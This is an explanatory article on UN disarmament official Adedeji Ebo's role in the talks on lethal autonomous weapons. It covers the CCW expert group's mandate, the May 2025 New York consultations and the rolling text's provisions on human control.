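# Adedeji Ebo's statements on lethal autonomous weapons and the Geneva expert group

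## Who Adedeji Ebo is and who speaks for the UN at the Geneva talks

Adedeji Ebo is a Nigerian political scientist and United Nations official. He is Director and Deputy to the High Representative at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that looks after disarmament treaties and services their meetings. One series of those meetings, in Geneva, concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Ebo's superior is Izumi Nakamitsu, who became High Representative on 1 May 2017, according to the European Leadership Network's profile *Izumi Nakamitsu*. She is nearly always the one who speaks for the office at the Geneva talks. Ebo made his clearest remarks on these weapons on her behalf in New York in May 2025.

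### The treaty and the expert group

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The Convention itself mostly contains general rules on scope, joining and amendment. Its five protocols contain the actual bans and restrictions, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. Campaigners against LAWS like to cite the laser protocol because states agreed on it in 1995, before armies had taken such lasers into general use. A treaty on LAWS under the CCW would most naturally be a sixth protocol. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that 128 states had joined the Convention as High Contracting Parties.

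These states began discussing LAWS at informal meetings in 2014. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference created a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the discussions, as recorded in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The group first met in 2017. Review conferences take place about every five years and decide what the Convention's members will work on next. Despite the word "experts" in the group's name, delegates speak for their governments, and any High Contracting Party may attend. Observers may also attend, including states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, 2026).

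How freely observers may speak is a recurring dispute. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript records the opening of the group's last session under the 2023 mandate, on 31 August 2026. Russia accepted the rules of procedure there, but said its acceptance would become void if non-governmental bodies politicised the work or accused states. Russia could set such terms because the group works by consensus, so it takes a decision only if no state formally objects.

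The group also works within a mandate written by the High Contracting Parties. The latest full mandate dates from their meeting of November 2023, and the United Nations (2025) reprinted it in the report of a later annual meeting. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. This meant working out what an agreement might contain without deciding its form, which could be a binding protocol or a political declaration.

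Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, took the limits seriously. "Nothing less, but also nothing more," he told delegates at the August opening. In an earlier speech, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he said that the group had never before had a three-year mandate and that agreeing a legally binding instrument went beyond that mandate. In September 2026, he told the preparatory committee for the next review conference that the work had taken 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year, plus many informal consultations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The November conference decided that the talks would continue until 2028.

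There is still no settled legal definition of a LAWS. The Reuters report that Al-Monitor (2026) carried in March describes systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a warhead inside, is a concrete case. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there, searching for radar signals, and dives into a radar of the right type when it detects one. People choose the area, the moment and the class of target, but not the particular radar, and one can argue about whether those choices amount to human control of the attack. In September 2026, In den Bosch reported that the group had agreed on a "characterization" of LAWS for use within the CCW, which is useful for the talks but is not a binding definition.

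### What a secretariat official can do there

UNODA is not a party to the Convention, so its officials cannot negotiate, vote or block a consensus. They can open or address a meeting, convey the High Representative's message and help the chair. The session of 31 August is a fair example of this modest role. In den Bosch welcomed the delegates, recalled the mandate, declared the session open and asked the Secretariat to play a video of Nakamitsu. He then thanked her and went on to the agenda.

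The rest of UNODA's role is administrative, and most of it falls to the CCW Implementation Support Unit, a small staff that serves the Convention. The unit circulated the agenda, In den Bosch's summary of the March session and his draft of the final report, all on his behalf or at his direction. It also collects delegations' statements for the website. Before both of the year's sessions, it sent out practical guidance on attending (UNODA, 2026). In den Bosch later thanked the unit and UNODA for their support. The drafts were his, including the "rolling text" that the group revised from 2024 on. He is a national diplomat whom the states chose as chair, so his words and his text do not represent UNODA's position.

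Secretariat staff sometimes take the floor. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), a list of speakers by a disarmament group that follows the talks closely, includes presentations by Secretariat staff on the Convention's finances, support unit, sponsorship programme and state of compliance. One of them also speaks between Russia and Austria during the long dispute over the final report. These are working-level contributions, like those of a parliamentary clerk.

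Nakamitsu's two messages of late summer 2026 give some idea of how far a senior official may go in pressing for a result. In August she told the group that "the window for effective international action is narrowing" and listed the issues on which states had moved closer: the characterization of LAWS, how international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to them, possible prohibitions and restrictions, and accountability. She then asked for consensus on a set of elements, the mandate's own phrase, but did not say that the instrument should be binding.

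Within about a week of the group's report, she was bolder. In her message to the preparatory committee, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) transcript, she raised the idea of a legally binding instrument but attributed it to others. She said the UN Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly stressed that the Review Conference was "the clearest path available" for a decision to negotiate one. She then urged states to seize the opportunity, which was clearly an endorsement, but one based on a position the Secretary-General had already taken in public. It seems reasonable to read a deputy's statements the same way. When someone in Ebo's post calls for a treaty on LAWS, he is primarily passing on the line of the Secretary-General and the High Representative, which he may or may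 not privately share.

UNODA is similarly careful in its own reporting. Its *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* describes a meeting that In den Bosch held for diplomats in New York. It reports that "some participants" welcomed progress towards a binding instrument, and that such an instrument is a priority "for many States".

### Ebo's career

Ebo worked on armies and police forces before he moved into disarmament. He studied international relations at Keele, then took a master's degree at the London School of Economics and a doctorate at Bayero University in Nigeria. He taught at the Nigerian Defence Academy, where he was an associate professor and headed the department of political science and defence studies until 2003. He then spent five years at the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance (DCAF), a foundation that advises governments on bringing their armed forces and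 police under civilian oversight. He founded its Africa programme and was among the lead experts on rebuilding Liberia's security forces after the country's two civil wars.

In 2008 he moved to the UN as the first chief of its Security Sector Reform Unit in New York. King's College London's *Adedeji Ebo* page lists his assignments in West Africa while he held that post: the UN office in Mali in 2013, the peacekeeping operation in Côte d'Ivoire in 2015 and 2016, and the regional office for West Africa and the Sahel from 2017 to 2019. In March 2020 he became chief of UNODA's Conventional Arms Branch, and that year he published a book on the UN and security sector reform, co-edited with Heiner Hänggi.

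Ebo was promoted to deputy head of the office effective 1 October, according to The Quest Times' *UN appoints BUK alumnus as director of disarmament office*. The year was almost certainly 2022, since the newspaper ran the story next to a headline about President Buhari's farewell visit to the UN, and Buhari left office in May 2023. Ebo welcomed the appointment on Twitter, writing that disarmament "is imperative for indivisible global peace" and naming hunger, ignorance and hate among the real enemies. He still held the post in January 2026, when he opened a conference in Accra on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons (UNODA, 2026).

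LAWS are a small part of Ebo's job. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) lists five speeches under his name or title from March to early August 2025. Three of them concern small arms or ammunition and one concerns LAWS. He often stands in for Nakamitsu, and the office says so when he does. For example, UNODA's *Director and Deputy to the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs Adedeji Ebo* (2025) describes him as addressing the Security Council on small arms "on behalf of" the High Representative on 10 November 2025.

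### Who spoke for UNODA, 2022 to 2026

The table starts with the first CCW meeting after Ebo's promotion. Its entries for the annual meetings come from the 2024 speaker list and from Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) and *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025). The GGE entries come from UNODA's lists of statements and three of its notices: *High Representative addresses the 2023 Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), *The time to act is now* (2024) and *High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu Delivers a Video Message* (2026). The entries for August and September 2026 come from the UN's transcripts.

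| Meeting | Speaker for UNODA |
|---|---|
| Annual meeting, November 2022 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| GGE, March 2023 | Nakamitsu |
| GGE, May 2023 | Unknown |
| Annual meeting, November 2023 | Unknown |
| GGE, March 2024 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| GGE, August 2024 | Unknown |
| Annual meeting, November 2024 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| GGE, March 2025 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| GGE, September 2025 | Unknown |
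| Annual meeting, November 2025 | Nobody |
| GGE, March 2026 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| GGE, August–September 2026 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| Preparatory committee, September 2026 | Nakamitsu, by video |
| Review Conference, November 2026 | Unknown |

Ebo does not appear in any of the rows. "Unknown" means only that no record of a UNODA speaker has been found, so he could in principle be the missing speaker in one of those rows. However, the speaker list for the November 2025 meeting has only an opening and the adoption of the final report, and only the Ugandan chair and the United States spoke. The meeting's decisions included the dates of the 2026 Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025).

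No statement by Ebo to the 2026 expert group, the preparatory committee or the Review Conference has been found, but the 2026 transcripts are not reliable enough to rule one out. The UNODA speaker at the openings of the August session and the preparatory committee is clearly Nakamitsu, because the chair introduces her. However, the UN produces the transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records. The name In den Bosch appears in them as "Indenbosch" and "Endemosh". A three-letter surname could easily get lost, so a search might miss a brief intervention by Ebo later in a session.

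Logistics probably explain most of the pattern. UNODA's leadership is in New York and the talks are in Geneva, so a recorded message from the head of the office is a simple and courteous solution, and a deputy has no reason to record a second one. Ebo's schedule is consistent with this. On 4 March 2024, the day the GGE began its first session of that year, he was speaking to the Security Council about Syria's chemical weapons. UNODA's list of statements for the next day includes Nakamitsu's video message to the GGE and Ebo's opening remarks to a meeting on small arms.

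The messages are short calls to action. UNODA headlined the March 2024 message with the words "the time to act is now". In November 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, Nakamitsu spoke about how the Convention's members could help prevent further suffering, after a year of humanitarian, political and diplomatic crises. The delegates then spent most of that day arguing over the rules of procedure.

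On 30 April 2024, an unidentified speaker gave opening remarks for UNODA at a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria hosted in Vienna, outside the Geneva series. The remarks were about legal reviews of new weapons, in which a state checks whether a weapon it is developing or buying would be lawful to use. UNODA's list gives the title of the remarks twice without naming a speaker, although nearly all the entries around it name the High Representative or her deputy. Ebo had run the Conventional Arms Branch, but that does not establish that he was the speaker. The list is also too inconsistent to identify the speaker by elimination. For 5 March 2024, it has opening remarks to the same small arms meeting under both Nakamitsu's title and Ebo's.

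It was clearly Ebo who welcomed the delegates to the informal consultations on LAWS on 12 May 2025. UNODA lists him by name for that event and for a meeting on ammunition management the same day, when Nakamitsu was opening a conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

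## What Ebo said at the New York consultations of May 2025

Ebo welcomed the delegates to the consultations on 12 May 2025 and gave closing remarks on 13 May. On its page for the meeting, UNODA lists both sets of remarks and states that the closing ones are online, so at least one text was published, but searches have found no readable copy, recording or transcript of either. Three accounts of the session do not quote him: UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) and Acheson's editorial (2025) in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*.

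These sources do not show whether Ebo used the phrase "meaningful human control" or what he thought states should prohibit or regulate. They also do not show whether he mentioned the Geneva group's work, the 2026 deadline for a treaty or the guiding principles that the CCW states endorsed in 2019. They do give his role at the meeting, the reasons for holding it and the position that the Secretary-General had already taken.

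### In what capacity he spoke

Ebo certainly gave the welcome. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists him first among the speakers, ahead of Secretary-General António Guterres. UN Photo's *Informal consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* shows him speaking beside Maritza Chan Valverde, the Costa Rican ambassador who chaired the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

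The evidence that Ebo gave the closing remarks is weaker but sufficient. Reaching Critical Will's list has a heading for the closing but no names under it. UNODA's meeting page identifies the closing speaker only by title, as the Director and Deputy to the High Representative. UNODA's news list has an entry for Ebo's "concluding remarks" dated 15 May, which must be the day the office posted them, since the meeting had ended two days earlier.

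Ebo stood in for Nakamitsu, the High Representative, at least for the welcome. The March programme listed her to give it, but the May version listed Ebo, probably because her conference on the Middle East fell on the same day. The meeting page describes the welcome as "on behalf of" the High Representative, so its contents are best treated as hers, whoever drafted it.

The closing remarks do not carry that label, so Ebo may have had more freedom in them. A closing speaker also normally responds to what delegates have said, so any emphasis of his own is more likely to appear there than in the welcome. But the missing label is only weak evidence that he had more freedom, because UNODA's list of statements omits it from the welcome too.

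Another UNODA official, political affairs officer René Holbach, presented the Secretary-General's report on LAWS to the meeting. Speakers also came from the UN's human rights and humanitarian offices, its Office on Drugs and Crime and its disarmament research institute. A remark from the meeting attributed to "the UN" in a news story could have come from any of them.

### Why the meeting took place in New York

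The General Assembly ordered the consultations in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024. According to Human Rights Watch, 166 states voted in favour and 15 abstained, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution provided for two days of informal talks in New York in 2025, open to all UN member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, scientists and industry.

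Widening access was a major purpose of the consultations, since dozens of UN members are outside the CCW and have no seat of their own in the Geneva group. Officials from 96 countries attended, and Human Rights Watch counted at least two dozen of those countries that had not joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states to have* describes the consultations as the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York.

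Under the resolution, delegates to the meeting were to consider the Secretary-General's report "in full complementarity with" the Geneva group and in a way that helped the group to fulfil its mandate. They could take up proposals that the group had not discussed in detail. The stated aim was to further the international community's understanding of the issues. The paragraphs that set up the meeting do not mention a legally binding agreement, although many participants wanted one and UN News described the goal as laying the groundwork for it.

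The preamble is similarly careful. In it, the UN General Assembly warned that these weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to non-state groups. It also recognised that new technologies might sometimes help to protect civilians, and it praised the Geneva group's "ongoing and valuable work". It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which states could vote for whether they wanted a treaty or thought existing law sufficient.

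### The line Guterres had set

Guterres's video message immediately followed Ebo's welcome, and the UN published it in full as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. Guterres said that international law should ban machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives without human control". He repeated his call for states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, a deadline they later missed. He also said that work around the world, including under the CCW, was "moving us in the right direction". He did not ask states to move the subject out of Geneva.

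The message relied on Guterres's report of the year before, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024, A/79/88), which the General Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. Most of the report summarises governments' submissions on how to define the weapons, the risks and benefits they saw, and what should happen next. The summary does not commit those governments to anything. Guterres gives his own position in the conclusions.

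Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes from Guterres's conclusions. He wrote of "widespread concern" that the weapons could change warfare significantly and "strain or even erode existing legal frameworks". He found "widespread recognition" that human control was essential for accountability, responsibility and compliance with international law, and a "strong sense that time is ..." for preventive action. He then called for a binding instrument by 2026.

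In May he reduced this to two principles on which he saw wide agreement, that human control over the use of force is essential and that time is running out. The main difference from his earlier position is that the message mentions only a ban. UN News reports that he had called for both prohibitions and regulations by 2026, which fits the two-tier approach. The message also does not mention the guiding principles. These omissions need not mean his policy had changed, since a short video greeting leaves little room to discuss regulating weapons that would remain legal.

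Guterres spoke of "human control" without the word "meaningful". The word matters to campaigners because a person can have some part in an attack without controlling it in any useful sense, for example by launching a weapon hours before it picks a target. Human Rights Watch says that the ICRC, civil society groups and many governments want to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The full phrase appears on UNODA's page for the consultations in the description of a side event organised by Austria and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so it isn't evidence that Ebo or his office used the phrase.

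In May 2025, UNODA's established position was therefore very likely the same as Guterres's, which was that humans should keep control of the use of force, that states should act quickly and conclude a binding instrument by 2026, and that the work in Geneva was valuable. Ebo was introducing Guterres's own message on Nakamitsu's behalf, so he is very unlikely to have contradicted any of this. But he may not have repeated all of it. Nakamitsu herself left out the demand for a binding instrument when she addressed the Geneva group in August 2026. His superiors' statements don't show whether Ebo also left it out or whether he added any emphasis of his own.

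UN News's quotation of Guterres differs slightly from his published message. It quotes him as saying there is "no place" for these weapons "in our world", while the message ends with a hope for a world in which they "have no place". No published text of Ebo's remarks is at hand to check a paraphrase against.

### The discussion between the welcome and the closing

After the opening, In den Bosch briefed delegates on the Geneva group and Holbach introduced the report. The next sessions covered law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, and then regional conferences about the weapons.

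Human rights were the most obvious addition to the Geneva agenda. The expert group works mainly with the law of armed conflict, but human rights law also applies in peacetime, so it covers police forces and border guards that acquire autonomous weapons. Algeria argued that such weapons challenge the right to life because they remove human judgement from decisions to kill, and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic brought the meeting a new report that extended the argument to the rights to peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy.

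The right to a remedy depends on finding someone to hold responsible. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states that worried this might not be possible. According to Human Rights Watch, a court would struggle to convict an operator for something a machine did unpredictably and for reasons the operator could not understand. There would also be legal obstacles to suing the programmers or the manufacturer.

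Delegates also disagreed about whether better engineering could fix biased targeting. Malawi feared that algorithms would lead to killing on the basis of skin colour, gender or race. According to Acheson, the UN's disarmament research institute suggested using larger and more inclusive datasets to address the problem. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police even more data about people who had not consented to it. Better data might well reduce some recognition errors, but the objection about consent would remain, as would the objection from states that think no machine should choose a human target, however accurate it is.

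Some participants suggested that a treaty might go beyond bans and require help for victims, environmental clean-up and measures against algorithmic bias. A few delegations replied that faithfully implementing existing humanitarian law would be enough.

Acheson reports that most of the states and civil society groups strongly supported a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counts more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating one. Both sources campaign for a treaty, and Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, so their summaries of the support deserve some caution. But Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, acknowledged to UN News that "we are not yet negotiating" and called this "a problem".

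### The states that wanted the work kept in Geneva

According to Acheson, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected to any parallel track. Of the four, only Russia had voted against the resolution that created the meeting. Australia, speaking for a group of 21 states, made the fullest recorded statement of this objection and warned that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, lists the group's members, which include Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and many smaller European states.

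Not all of the 21 necessarily opposed regulation, since there is a reasonable argument for a single forum. The Geneva talks include the military powers whose weapons a treaty would need to cover, and a second process might divide the effort or produce a text that those powers ignored. In a briefing published by the Government of the Netherlands, In den Bosch told countries that felt excluded that they were welcome in Geneva as observers, or better still could join the Convention.

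But observer status does not solve the veto problem. Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations, and adding members would not prevent that. Brazil complained in New York of a "diminishing culture of consensus", in which states behave as if each had a veto over substance and even agendas. Egypt said technology was moving much faster than diplomacy and asked whether the group was chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate.

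According to Acheson, most participants saw the New York talks as a complement to Geneva, as the resolution had required. Amnesty International went further and urged states to have the General Assembly set up negotiations the following year. Ebo was closing a debate about the future of both processes, and his own office, UNODA, had organised the New York meeting and also supported the Geneva group.

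## The eleven guiding principles, the rolling text and the two-tier approach

The rolling text that the Geneva group debated in September 2025 is dated 12 May 2025, the day Ebo welcomed the delegates in New York, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In den Bosch had proposed the text in August 2024 as a draft of what an agreement might contain. He built on the group's earlier conclusions, the best known of which are the eleven guiding principles of 2019.

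### The guiding principles

The group worked out most of the principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The letters in the table are those of the original list.

| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| Law | International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS (a). States should consider how the new technologies could help them comply with the law (h). |
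| Human responsibility | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines (b). Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use, and its quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon (c). States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command (d). |
| Weapons reviews and testing | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon (e). They should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment (g). |
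| Security risks | States should consider physical security, hacking, false data, acquisition by terrorists and proliferation (f). |
| Policy and forum | Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human (i) or hamper peaceful uses of it (j). The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject (k). |

The principles do not define LAWS or ban any weapon. Principle (c) sets no minimum level of human involvement, so an army can claim to follow it whether its operators approve every strike or program in a type of target and leave. In 2019 the group could not agree whether the next step should be a treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of existing obligations or nothing.

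States that want to keep the subject in Geneva can cite principle (k), but it describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which does not rule out others.

### The five boxes

In March 2026, delegates debated the 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It has five boxes with Roman numerals and no headings, and it opens with the proviso that no part has consensus until every part does. In den Bosch revised the rolling text several times up to June 2026. In July he circulated a draft of the group's final report, in which the boxes had become numbered paragraphs.

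Box I characterizes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if people can also use it without killing anyone. Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box I* (2025) for dropping the word "lethal" because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it.

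In its final report, the group replaced the reference to functional integration with one to weapons and components "operating together". The change could matter a good deal, according to international lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A missile battery may use data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so the station fell outside the old wording. The new wording might cover sensors and software that are merely able to feed into an attack, and states might then have to review the legality of such components. But In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning had not changed.

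Under Box II, international humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS and imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also includes the Martens clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. Little of this is new, but the United States objected to the statement that the law applies regardless of the technology. According to the United Nations transcript, it pointed out that mines and incendiary weapons have their own rules. In den Bosch removed the reference to technology the next day.

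Box III, the core of the text, prohibits using LAWS that cause superfluous injury, are inherently indiscriminate or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits using LAWS to attack civilians or civilian objects, or "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Paragraph 6 states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS lawful, and paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure it.

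Paragraph 4 of the box concerned making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, with an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. Acheson reports that in January 2026 one observer complained that the drafters had copied the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but left out that treaty's reporting duties. In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations transcript.

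Box IV covers the life of the weapon. States should carry out legal reviews, repeat them after significant modifications, test the systems and train the people who use them. They should also reduce bias in the system and its data, as well as automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. The box introduces these measures with "in addition to their legal obligations", words that Human Rights Watch wanted to delete because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges many states to review new weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, in *Box IV* (2026), also doubted the value of the "realistic simulations" that the box recommends for testing. It thought they could indicate how simple, deterministic systems would behave but could not reliably test more complex ones.

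Box V concerns accountability. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about LAWS, much as in principle (b). States should give personnel understandable interfaces, instructions and training, and must have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations because it saw this as interference in domestic affairs. Pakistan did not consider it intrusive, since each state could decide how to set up its mechanism. Stop Killer Robots argued in *Box V* (2026) that accountability is only possible if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

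### The two-tier approach and a worked example

Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Article 36 (2025), a British group, found this structure in an earlier version of Box III. In September 2026, Switzerland said it would judge the final draft partly by whether it kept the logic of this approach. In an opening message to the expert group, a UN Secretariat speaker, most likely Nakamitsu in March 2025, similarly looked forward to an instrument with "concrete prohibitions and regulations", according to the UN transcript.

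The disagreement is mostly about how many weapons to prohibit. The November 2024 version of the rolling text included a ban on LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025, a softer statement that such control "is needed" had replaced the ban, and most of the remaining prohibitions covered things that were already illegal.

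Suppose an army has a loitering munition (a drone like the Harpy) that circles over a road and attacks vehicles. If a soldier picks out a lorry on a screen and the drone only steers into it, the drone is not acting as a LAWS, because a person identified and selected the target. If the crew loads a profile of armoured vehicles and the drone finds and strikes one by itself, it is a LAWS under Box I.

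In a harder, intermediate case, the crew might see a column of six tanks and order the drone to hit any one of them. On 4 September, In den Bosch put on record that a "specific group of targets", such as a formation the attackers have identified themselves, differs from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The column looks like such a group, so this use might fall outside the characterization. But according to the United Nations transcript, he also recorded that what matters is what a system is capable of doing, and the same drone could hunt for any tank. It is not obvious how to reconcile the two understandings.

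If the drone is a LAWS and its software could not distinguish military lorries from civilian ones in any realistic setting, the army could never lawfully use it. The rule on anticipating and limiting effects depends more on the circumstances. The crew might be able to predict the drone's effects over an empty desert track but not over a road full of refugees, where a tractor can look like an armoured vehicle from above. The drone would then be legal over the track but prohibited over the road.

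A legal attack would still have limits under paragraph 7. The commander should restrict the types of target, perhaps to tanks and armoured personnel carriers, the area, perhaps to four kilometres of road, and the number of strikes. The attack should also have a time limit, say twenty minutes, since civilians might arrive later. The rolling text contains no such figures, so two armies could choose very different ones. The drone should also be unable to make significant changes to its mission, such as learning during the flight to attack a new kind of vehicle, without human intervention.

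Supervision is the loosest of these requirements. States should ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone with a twenty-minute self-destruct timer would therefore satisfy this requirement, even if nobody was watching the drone and it had no radio link for calling off the attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict targets further, limiting LAWS to objects that are military objectives by nature. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a military objective only because of how the army was using it, whereas a tank is one by nature and will nearly always still be one when the drone arrives. The paper cites paragraph 7E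 of the December text as an earlier version of this rule, although the wording there is only "military objects". The July draft had no such restriction.

### What kind of human control

Stop Killer Robots told the group that the core components of "meaningful human control" include an adequate understanding of how the system functions and sufficient limits on its operation and effects. By this standard, a crew that does not know what its drone will mistake for a tank lacks meaningful human control, even if a crew member has to press a button before every strike.

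"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a compromise. "Judgement" leaves room for a commander whose main contribution is a decision made before launch. "Context-appropriate" allows the degree of control to vary, which is sensible, since a ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea has seconds to react and few civilians nearby. But the term also makes it easier for each army to decide how much control is appropriate. Russia would be content with that, since it accepts that human control is important but, according to the United Nations transcript, wants to let states choose its forms and methods.

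The two phrases could lead to much the same rules in practice. Human Rights Watch told delegates that the exact term mattered less than an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. "Context appropriate human involvement" would be a weaker requirement. One delegation preferred that phrase and said that Britain had suggested something similar, according to another United Nations transcript.

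At the last session the wording became "control and human judgment". On its own, that phrase leaves open whether the control has to be human. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control. In October, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reported that phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the UN text. Some of those phrases had been dropped, but In den Bosch still listed a requirement for control and human judgment among the agreed elements.

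### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Under an earlier rolling text, states were to ensure that the effects of LAWS were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December 2025 version omitted this wording. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for it back, and In den Bosch restored the four concepts in the July draft.

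Pakistan gave the clearest defence of them in September. People have to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether an attack will be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when investigators need to establish who was responsible. If the drone in the example hit a school bus, investigators might learn from a log that it had classified the bus as a troop carrier, but they would still need to find out whether the cause was poor training data, bad weather or the commander's choice of profile.

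Russia had said earlier in the same meeting that it still did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how armies would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but said that merely mentioning the terms would be a problem. The objection is partly reasonable, since engineers disagree about what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output. The qualifier "adequately" had left some room for such doubts, but In den Bosch removed it because delegations found it ambiguous.

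On 3 September he gave more detail on what the concepts required. It is unclear whether they remained after the final night of talks. In his summary for the preparatory committee, he mentioned only a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

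### Weapons that target people

Neither the July draft nor the December text bans LAWS that target people. The ICRC proposed banning systems that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact" or that have a target profile representing people. The proposal would ban a drone that searched for body heat or a human outline, but the drone in the example would probably remain legal because its profile represents vehicles, even though its strikes would kill the people inside them.

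The ICRC's main argument is that a machine would have to recognise when a person may no longer be attacked. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter but must stop if the fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and either can happen within seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of violating the law. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

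Stop Killer Robots adds that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but cannot eliminate it, so the errors would do the most harm to groups that already suffer discrimination. Human Rights Watch also objects to the loss of human dignity.

Existing law already forbids an army to use a weapon that cannot respect surrender where people are likely to surrender, but it leaves that judgement to the army that wants to use the weapon. The case for a specific ban is strongest here, because errors would be hard to see from outside and impossible to reverse.

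### The case for restating existing law

Russia argues that humanitarian law already covers these weapons fully and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It also expects LAWS to bring significant humanitarian advantages. The United States was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but opposed the paragraph that used them as "a new prohibition", arguing that existing prohibitions already covered the matter. It also objected to the phrase "attack by LAWS", since LAWS are not persons and cannot make anything the object of an attack. This objection is in keeping with principle (i), and the proposed alternative, "by means of", is clearer about who is attacking.

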